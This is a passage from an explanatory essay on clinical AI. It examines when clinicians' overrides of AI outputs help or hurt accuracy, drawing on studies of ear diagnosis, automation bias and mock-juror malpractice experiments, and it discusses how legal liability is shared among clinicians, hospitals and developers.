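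The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for many tools. In the Boston test of Epic's model, one sepsis alert in seven was right. Dismissing a false alert is always correct, so *c* is 1, and a nurse improves accuracy as long as *p* is more than a sixth of *q*. By that standard, she should dismiss nearly every alert. But suppose that dismissing a true alert does 17 times as much harm as acting on a false one. Her dismissals then reduce harm only if she is more than about 2.8 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one (17 ÷ 6). Seeing that a flagged patient had just come back from physiotherapy, which was three times as common in patients without sepsis, would only just justify dismissing the alert.

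Accurate confidence signals can help even if the clinician gets no better at spotting errors. Suppose a tool marks 80% of its outputs as confident, and that 98% of those are right but only 58% of the rest are. Overall, 90% of its outputs are right. A clinician who catches only 40% of wrong outputs would reach a final accuracy of 88.7% by considering an override for every output. Accepting all the confident outputs and considering overrides only for the rest would raise that to 92.1%. This gain depends on the tool being wrong more often in the outputs it doesn't mark as confident, which the hospital should test on its own patients.

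### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

A recent study of ear disease gives enough detail to apply the formula. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three were professors who specialise in ear disease, five were senior trainees and five junior trainees. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's answers on the screen. The main task was to decide whether each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or neither, and the doctors also looked for four other findings.

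| Accuracy | AI alone | Doctors alone, range of the three groups | Doctors with AI, range of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perforation, fluid or neither | 95.0% | 54.4–78.7% | 86.6–93.8% |
| Inflamed eardrum | 94.0% | 75.4–87.6% | 88.4–91.7% |
| Retracted eardrum | 98.0% | 94.2–96.6% | 97.3–99.0% |
| Fungal infection | 97.0% | 96.0–96.3% | 95.8–98.2% |
| Ventilation tube | 99.0% | 99.2–99.8% | 98.4–99.7% |

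The AI helped the doctors greatly with the main task, but every group still did worse than the AI alone. Some groups scored higher than the AI on the last three findings, where the doctors had already been nearly as good as the AI or better. These differences are too small to show that working together was better.

In the main task, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's answer in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The doctors then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and 31.7% of those final diagnoses were correct. The professors were right in 42% of their rejections and the junior trainees in 17%.

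Since the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, the doctors saw 1,235 right outputs and 65 wrong ones. They gave a different answer for about 8% of the right outputs and the correct answer for roughly half of the wrong ones. *pc* was therefore about 6 or 7 times *q*, but it had to be more than 19 times *q* for overriding to help. The doctors' overall accuracy was 90.1%, about 5 points lower than if they had accepted every AI answer. Some of their errors were probably not caused by disagreement with the AI. In 33 cases, a doctor first gave the same correct answer as the AI and then a wrong one three months later. If those 33 later answers were counted as correct, the doctors' accuracy would be 92.6%, still below the AI's.

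If the doctors had spotted errors equally well in a weaker tool, their overrides would have improved accuracy as long as that tool was right less than about 87% of the time. The results therefore don't show that doctors should stop overriding AI in general.

These results also don't show that the AI could safely work alone. The researchers left out every image on which two specialists disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The AI was trained on images from the same hospital, and the doctors couldn't examine the patient or ask about symptoms. The AI has no category for some diseases, such as congenital cholesteatoma, a growth behind the eardrum. A doctor might notice one but would get no credit for it in the test.

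The study also shows why a developer shouldn't treat every override as a correction. Retraining the AI to match the doctors' final answers in the 104 rejected cases would have taught it 71 wrong diagnoses. An experienced colleague should review disputed cases before the developer uses them for retraining, particularly when a junior doctor rejected the output. Barring junior doctors from overriding the AI would be a mistake, because they were right in 8 of their 48 rejections.

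Evidence that AI can outperform doctors extends beyond reading images. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, which found that a language model did better than physicians on reasoning tasks. The researchers noted that real decisions also draw on scans and bedside examination, and called for trials in actual care.

### How flawed advice affects trained doctors

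A doctor can also lower accuracy by accepting wrong outputs, as automation bias predicts. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians and left it unaltered for the rest.

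Physicians offered unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the advice, so the averages include some who never saw it. The effect on those who read a flawed answer was probably larger than the averages suggest.

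Many physicians still reached the correct diagnosis when the advice was flawed. If the second group matched the first on the three cases with sound advice, it put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). These physicians must have ignored or corrected the errors, or never consulted the advice.

The trial is good evidence that a course on AI does not eliminate automation bias, but it doesn't show that the course was useless, because every physician had taken it. It also doesn't show that doctors would do better without the tool, since no group worked without one. The advice was wrong in half of the cases, which is much more often than it should be in practice, so the physicians might have been more watchful than a doctor who sees one error in 200 answers.

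### Why a falling override rate proves little

Hospitals and developers often treat fewer overrides as a sign that clinicians trust a tool and use it well. The formula shows why this can be wrong. The override rate is *aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*, so it combines mistaken overrides with justified ones. With a tool that is right 90% of the time and *c* at 0.80, it could fall in at least two ways:

| | Right outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | Override rate | Final accuracy |
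|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 70% | 11.5% | 91.1% |
| Clinicians stop checking carefully | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 88.7% |
| Clinicians learn which outputs to trust | 1% | 70% | 7.9% | 94.7% |

A manager who saw only the override rate would record an improvement in both cases, although in one of them patients are worse off.

The override rate can also depend on who uses the tool. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slow to break down these drugs. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts and rheumatologists 57%. If the rheumatologists saw fewer patients, the hospital's rate would fall without anyone making a better decision. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and about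 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could take it again.

A high override rate doesn't prove that an alert has failed, either. In a randomised trial, doctors overrode most of the kidney-disease alerts, yet their patients' blood pressure improved more than under usual care. Doctors who received the alerts ordered a recommended treatment for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% in the comparison group. Some apparently dismissed the alert and then followed its advice later in the visit.

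Some "override rates" measure a formula's decisions rather than clinicians'. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report cutting the rate from 87.6% to 33.3% in 6,689 old hospital cases. No clinician reviewed the AI's diagnoses for the study. A formula accepted or rejected each one based on the model's rating of its own confidence, the answer's similarity to the recorded diagnosis, and the answer's length. The rate fell largely because the researchers adjusted the formula's settings. This could help in designing a filter, but it is not evidence that doctors trusted the AI more.

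*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. A hospital would do better to estimate *p* and *q* by having experienced clinicians review a random sample of overridden and accepted outputs without knowing which is which. The sample should include accepted outputs because automation bias shows up there. In the table, about 6.6% of accepted outputs are wrong when clinicians stop checking carefully, and about 3.3% are wrong when they learn which outputs to trust. A sample of 100 could easily miss that difference, so the hospital would need several hundred.

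### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Many regulators rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that they rely on clinicians too much for this, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, notes that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

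Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) set out four conditions that would make a clinician's judgement an effective safeguard. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises them, the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The evidence on overrides supports all four conditions, but also suggests that a hospital could meet them and still get poor decisions.

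To override a tool well, clinicians need to know where that particular tool fails, which they could learn from a notice like the sample one for the invented sepsis score. They also need to notice things about the patient that the tool may have missed, such as the dialysis catheter that Hart saw. General knowledge of AI is not enough. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had studied how language models go wrong, but they couldn't tell from this which of the six answers were false. The doctors in the ear study saw no confidence scores, and most of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis.

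Clinicians don't always use the time they have. The ear doctors had a minute for each image and took a median of three seconds, with or without AI. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and flawed advice still misled some of them. Yu describes what clinicians need as "cognitive space", which seems more accurate than "time" because a doctor also needs the attention to question an answer that looks right. Lack of time is probably a bigger problem on a busy ward than in either study.

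Clinicians who have the authority to override a tool can make bad overrides as well as good ones. The doctors in the ear study were free to reject any answer, and they scored lower than they would have by accepting every one. Clinicians still need this authority, because someone has to be able to refuse an output that would hurt a patient, but it is also necessary to check how well they use it.

Clinicians need to be able to intervene in time. In Strom and colleagues' trial, clinicians could get around the hard stop, but three patients still received treatment late. An override that requires a phone call may be acceptable for a routine prescription but dangerous in an emergency.

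Even a clinician who meets all four conditions sees only her own patients, so she is unlikely to notice that a tool misses more disease in one group than in another. Abulibdeh (2026) argues in *Who's really in the loop?* that a single reviewer can also easily miss harms that affect people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves argue that hospitals should build oversight into their organisation and technology instead of relying on individual clinicians to be vigilant.

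A hospital should measure whether overrides improve decisions, both overall and for each group of patients. If overrides make decisions worse, the hospital can show clinicians the tool's error rates, add a tested confidence signal, or have a second reader review cases where the clinician and the tool disagree. If clinicians keep correcting the same error, the hospital should get the tool fixed so that patients don't depend on somebody catching it every time.

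## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides a tool

A doctor who overrides a tool's warning about a thyroid lump gains no legal benefit if she is right, but if she is wrong and the patient sues, the record will show that the tool had flagged the lump.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues an American clinician for negligence has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury for which the law awards damages. Much of the argument is usually about the breach. A clinician breaches the duty by providing care that falls below the standard of care for a competent clinician in the same specialty with the same resources.

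Clinicians can be wrong and still meet the standard of care. A radiologist who misses a faint tumour isn't negligent if a competent colleague could easily have missed it too. In a negligence case, each side normally calls expert witnesses to explain what competent clinicians do, and if the case reaches trial, a jury usually decides which experts to believe.

### The four cases

An output can prove right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or override it:

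| | The output proves right | The output proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | Usually no harm and no claim | Patient may be harmed, and the clinician is exposed if her care was below standard |
| Clinician overrides it | Patient may be harmed, and the clinician is exposed if her care was below standard | Usually no harm and no claim |

A clinician who follows a tool's wrong recommendation can't defend herself just by blaming the software. Suppose a tool recommends five times the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, and a doctor gives it and harms the patient. Few competent doctors would have given that dose, so she will probably be liable. If the tool had recommended the usual dose and it had harmed the patient, she would probably not be liable, because most doctors would have given it too.

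The same reasoning protects a doctor who rejects the higher dose and gives the usual one, even if the tool was right. Existing law therefore gives doctors a reason to act on AI advice only when it agrees with ordinary practice. Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that for now AI is safest as a confirmatory tool. But if doctors use AI only to confirm standard treatment, it can't help them improve on it.

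Clinicians have less protection in diagnosis, because radiology has no equivalent of a usual dose. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which predates most clinical AI, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on why missed findings are hard to defend. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, they can see it themselves and wonder how a trained specialist missed it. A defence lawyer can argue that this is hindsight, but the argument is weaker if software marked the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

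Fear of liability discourages clinicians from doing less than a tool recommends much more than it discourages them from doing more. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a spot that the software flagged, the patient could die and the radiologist could be sued. If the software clears the scan but she orders another test that proves unnecessary, the patient faces expense, worry and perhaps some radiation, and few patients sue over that. The pressure to act on the tool's warnings is bad for patients when many of them are false alarms.

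### Experiments with mock jurors

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and others at Brown University published the best-known experiment in 2025. They had 1,334 adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*). They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who answered no, which counted as siding with the patient.

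| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a finding looked worse when AI had correctly flagged it than when no AI was used. In the brain bleed case, the correct flag raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share fell from 56.3% to 50.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said there is "a real potential for legal repercussions" when a radiologist misses something that AI correctly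 finds.

Telling jurors the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, removed the penalty in the brain bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen one condition and its outcome as more severe than the other.

Error rates can also mislead a jury. The 1% in the third version is the false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that are abnormal. A juror could easily take it to mean that the AI misses 1% of bleeds, which would suggest that this one was very hard to see. But suppose 200 of every 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI has both error rates in the table. It would flag about 204 scans, half of them correctly, and miss 98 of the 200 bleeds. If the AI misses nearly half of all bleeds, its missing this one is poor evidence that the bleed was hard to see. A jury would also need to hear the AI's sensitivity,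 the share of bleeds it detects.

#### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein, Baird and others then tested whether people judge a radiologist differently if she reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI correctly flagged and the radiologist dismissed. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 52.9% when she had looked once before seeing it and again afterwards.

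Both radiologists missed the bleed, and the one who read the scan twice missed it both times. Jurors may have given her credit for effort or for forming her own view, but the study didn't test either explanation. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

Reading scans first without the software also guards against automation bias, so the legal incentive may encourage good practice here, although the extra reading takes time. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up.

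#### Accepting advice about treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the legal theory that doctors are safest from liability when they give the usual treatment. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice and gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

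| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice raised the doctor's score by about 1.2 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, which is the reverse of what legal theory predicts.

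In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. The American results showed the same pattern, but the effects were much weaker. The AI's support now raised ratings by about 0.4 points, and the standard dose raised them by about 0.3. When the AI recommended the higher dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. Rejecting a recommendation for the standard dose still received the lowest rating, but at 4.74 it was above the middle of the scale.

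They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than the American public. They rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice at about 6, whether the AI recommended the standard dose or the higher one. The surveys in both countries give little support to the common belief that malpractice law will stop doctors from using AI. If anything, clinicians have more to worry about when they disagree with the AI.

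#### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short story and answered alone, whereas jurors in a trial hear rival experts, watch lawyers question them and then deliberate together. That 72.9% of participants sided with the patient therefore doesn't mean patients would win 72.9% of trials. A patient's lawyers could also challenge an error rate that participants had to accept.

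The experiments use stories in which the doctor's decision is already known to have harmed the patient, which is often the hardest thing to prove. They don't measure how often an override causes harm, how often harmed patients sue, or how many cases settle. Tobia and colleagues point out that settlements depend on what both sides expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes matter beyond the few cases that reach trial. The experiments are better evidence of which way an AI output pushes jurors than of any clinician's actual risk.

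### Whether the standard of care could come to require AI

The standard of care changes as clinicians change what they do. If most radiologists start using software to look for brain bleeds, a patient whose radiologist did not use it could argue that her care was below standard. Gerke and her colleagues held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, according to Medical Economics. The surgeons did not think AI was part of the standard of care yet, but many expected it to be.

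Courts occasionally require more of doctors than their profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test patients under 40. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed it. In many states, a doctor also has a defence if a respectable minority of her colleagues practise as she does, which should for some time protect doctors who work without AI.

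A duty to use AI would be different from a duty to obey it, since competent radiologists might all run the software and still reject some of its flags. But if juries hold radiologists liable for every rejection that turns out badly, a duty to use the software could in practice become a duty to obey it. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that malpractice law could push doctors into deferring to machines until they lost the skill to notice the machines' mistakes.

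Average accuracy is also a weak basis for a duty to follow a tool. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that legal responsibility should rest on institutional validation and explainability, not on statistical performance alone, because an overall gain can hide systematic harm to minority groups. The invented software described earlier misses 5% of cancers overall but 15% in one ethnic group, so requiring doctors to follow it would make care worse for that group. Under a fairer rule, clinicians would be expected to use a tool only for groups of patients in whom it has been shown to work.

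### How developers and hospitals pass on responsibility

A patient can sue the hospital or the developer as well as the clinician. American hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of their employees, including most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes the hospital's liability for them less certain. A patient can also argue that the hospital was itself negligent, for example by buying a tool without checking it.

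Suing the developer is harder. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful, but most American courts have been reluctant to treat health care software as a product, partly because a clinician makes the final decision. The patient may also have to show what was wrong with the design and propose a better one. Glenn Cohen, in remarks that Patient Safety Learning reposted, raised this problem and the difficulty of getting information about how an AI system works. The EU, however, adopted a directive in 2024 that treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

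#### Contracts

A developer can reduce its liability in advance through its contract with a hospital. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. In a hold-harmless clause, one party promises not to hold the other responsible for them. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer and the hospital equally at fault. Each would normally pay $1 million, but if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it may have to pay the full $2 million.

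If the hospital bears the cost instead of the developer, the patient gets the same money, provided the hospital can pay. But the developer then has less reason to fix the tool, and the hospital can't retrain it. An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, advises hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers bear their fair share of liability and that override disclaimers shifting it to users. It argues that hospitals are in a good position to bargain because many vendors want to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. Hospitals probably have more bargaining power with a start-up that has one product than with the company that runs their entire record system.

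Contracts can also shift liability to the developer. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Accepting liability gives hospitals some evidence that a developer trusts its tool.

#### The learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn about the drug's risks by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. An AI developer that told clinicians its sepsis model performs badly in people on chemotherapy could similarly argue that it had met its duty, and that the clinicians were responsible for what they did with the warning.

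The doctrine makes sense for a drug because the doctor chooses it for a particular patient and can prescribe something else. A ward nurse didn't choose the sepsis score, can't replace it and may never have seen the warning. The doctrine fits much better when a tool is optional, comes with a clear notice and leaves the clinician time to consider it. It should not protect a developer who knew about a weakness and told nobody.

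#### The superseding cause defence

A defendant can also argue that someone else's later act, known as a superseding cause, broke the link between its mistake and the injury. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, and a nurse gives it without checking the chart. The developer might argue that it owes nothing because the nurse's failure to override the recommendation was the real cause of the injury.

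Courts generally accept this defence only if the later act was hard to foresee. Automation bias is well documented, so a developer can easily foresee that busy clinicians will sometimes accept a wrong output. The defence should therefore fail in most ordinary cases. It can still help a developer, because it gives the patient another issue to contest and focuses the trial on the nurse's conduct.

### California's attempt to bar the defence

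AB 2575, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have barred this defence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the clause applied to anyone who had developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool, so it covered hospitals as well as developers.

The clause would still have let defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. In the allergy case, the developer could have told the jury that the nurse ignored a clear warning in the chart, and the jury could have found her 70% at fault. The developer would still have been liable for its 30%. Allowing evidence of comparative fault answers much of the opponents' complaint that the bill's liability provisions were overly restrictive, since a developer would not have had to bear the nurse's share of the blame.

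California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But because AB 2575 failed, a defendant there can still try to put all the blame on the nurse.

### Whether clinicians absorb blame for systems they do not control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. Lawton and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to medicine. Their argument runs roughly like this:

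1. People should bear liability for a decision only so far as they understood it and could control it.
2. A clinician who uses AI often does little more than check that the output makes sense, without knowing how the system reached it.
3. The law still treats the decision as hers.
4. She therefore absorbs liability that should fall partly on others.

The second premise is true only of some tools. A radiologist who reads a whole scan herself has far more control than a nurse with 40 alerts to answer. The third is broadly right about the US. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers remain the liable party in most states. But "providers" includes hospitals, and an employed nurse will rarely pay damages herself. She has more to fear from losing her job or licence, and from the distress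 of having harmed someone. Lawton and colleagues also worry about this distress, which doctors call the "second victim" experience.

The main argument for holding the doctor responsible is that somebody has to answer to the patient. A patient knows her doctor but may never have heard of the developer. If the doctor could always blame the software, the patient might find nobody willing to explain what happened. The doctor can also examine her and notice things the software did not detect, so it seems right to hold the doctor responsible for looking. Most of the surgeons in Gerke's focus groups accepted that final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI.

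This is a good reason for the doctor to explain the mistake, apologise and help put it right, but a much weaker reason for her or her insurer to pay for all of it. A surgeon whose patient is hurt by a faulty implant owes the patient an explanation, but the manufacturer may owe the compensation. Toro-Tobon argues that the "clinician in the loop" model moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. When it does, developers and hospitals have less reason to prevent mistakes that doctors can't reliably catch.

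### Proposals to share liability

The American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also takes aim at developers' indemnity clauses. Its guiding idea, according to Tanner, is that accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Applied to a patient on chemotherapy whose sepsis a tool fails to flag, that idea gives different answers depending on what went wrong:

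| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The developer knew the tool missed such cases and told nobody | Developer |
| The developer told the hospital, which never told the ward | Hospital |
| The ward knew, but one nurse had too many patients to check | Hospital |
| The nurse knew and had time, but ignored a patient with a fever and a racing pulse | Nurse |

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the association went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors.

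The last proposal is fair, because doctors shouldn't bear the risk of a tool they had no choice about using. The protection for physicians is harder to assess, and the association has an obvious interest in it. Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell doctors to review every output carefully, a developer could say that any doctor who missed an error had not used the tool as intended, and the protection would do little for doctors. If the protection covered doctors who barely looked at the output, they would have one less reason to check it.

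Shared liability also has to cover systems that act with less supervision. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He says Utah is considering shared liability, and points to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there and has taken out malpractice insurance. A clinician can hardly be at fault for failing to override a renewal she never saw, so the case for making the developer liable is strongest for tools like this.

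In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) notes that institutions often don't settle who is responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a tool. Agyei proposes assigning these duties for the tool's whole life, along with arrangements for investigating incidents and for informing and compensating patients. A hospital could do much of this without a new law, and a written record of who was supposed to act would make it easier for a court to decide who failed. Berz adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose evidence it controls, which gives developers and hospitals a reason to preserve their logs.

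Dividing liability among several parties could still leave the patient worse off. She might have to sue a doctor, a hospital and a software company, and each could blame the other two. One solution is for the hospital to compensate her in full and then recover the developer's share. The hospital chose the tool, holds most of the records and can afford lawyers more easily than she can. But a small rural hospital would struggle to recover anything from a large company, so this would work only if developers had to carry insurance and could not use a contract to avoid paying their share.
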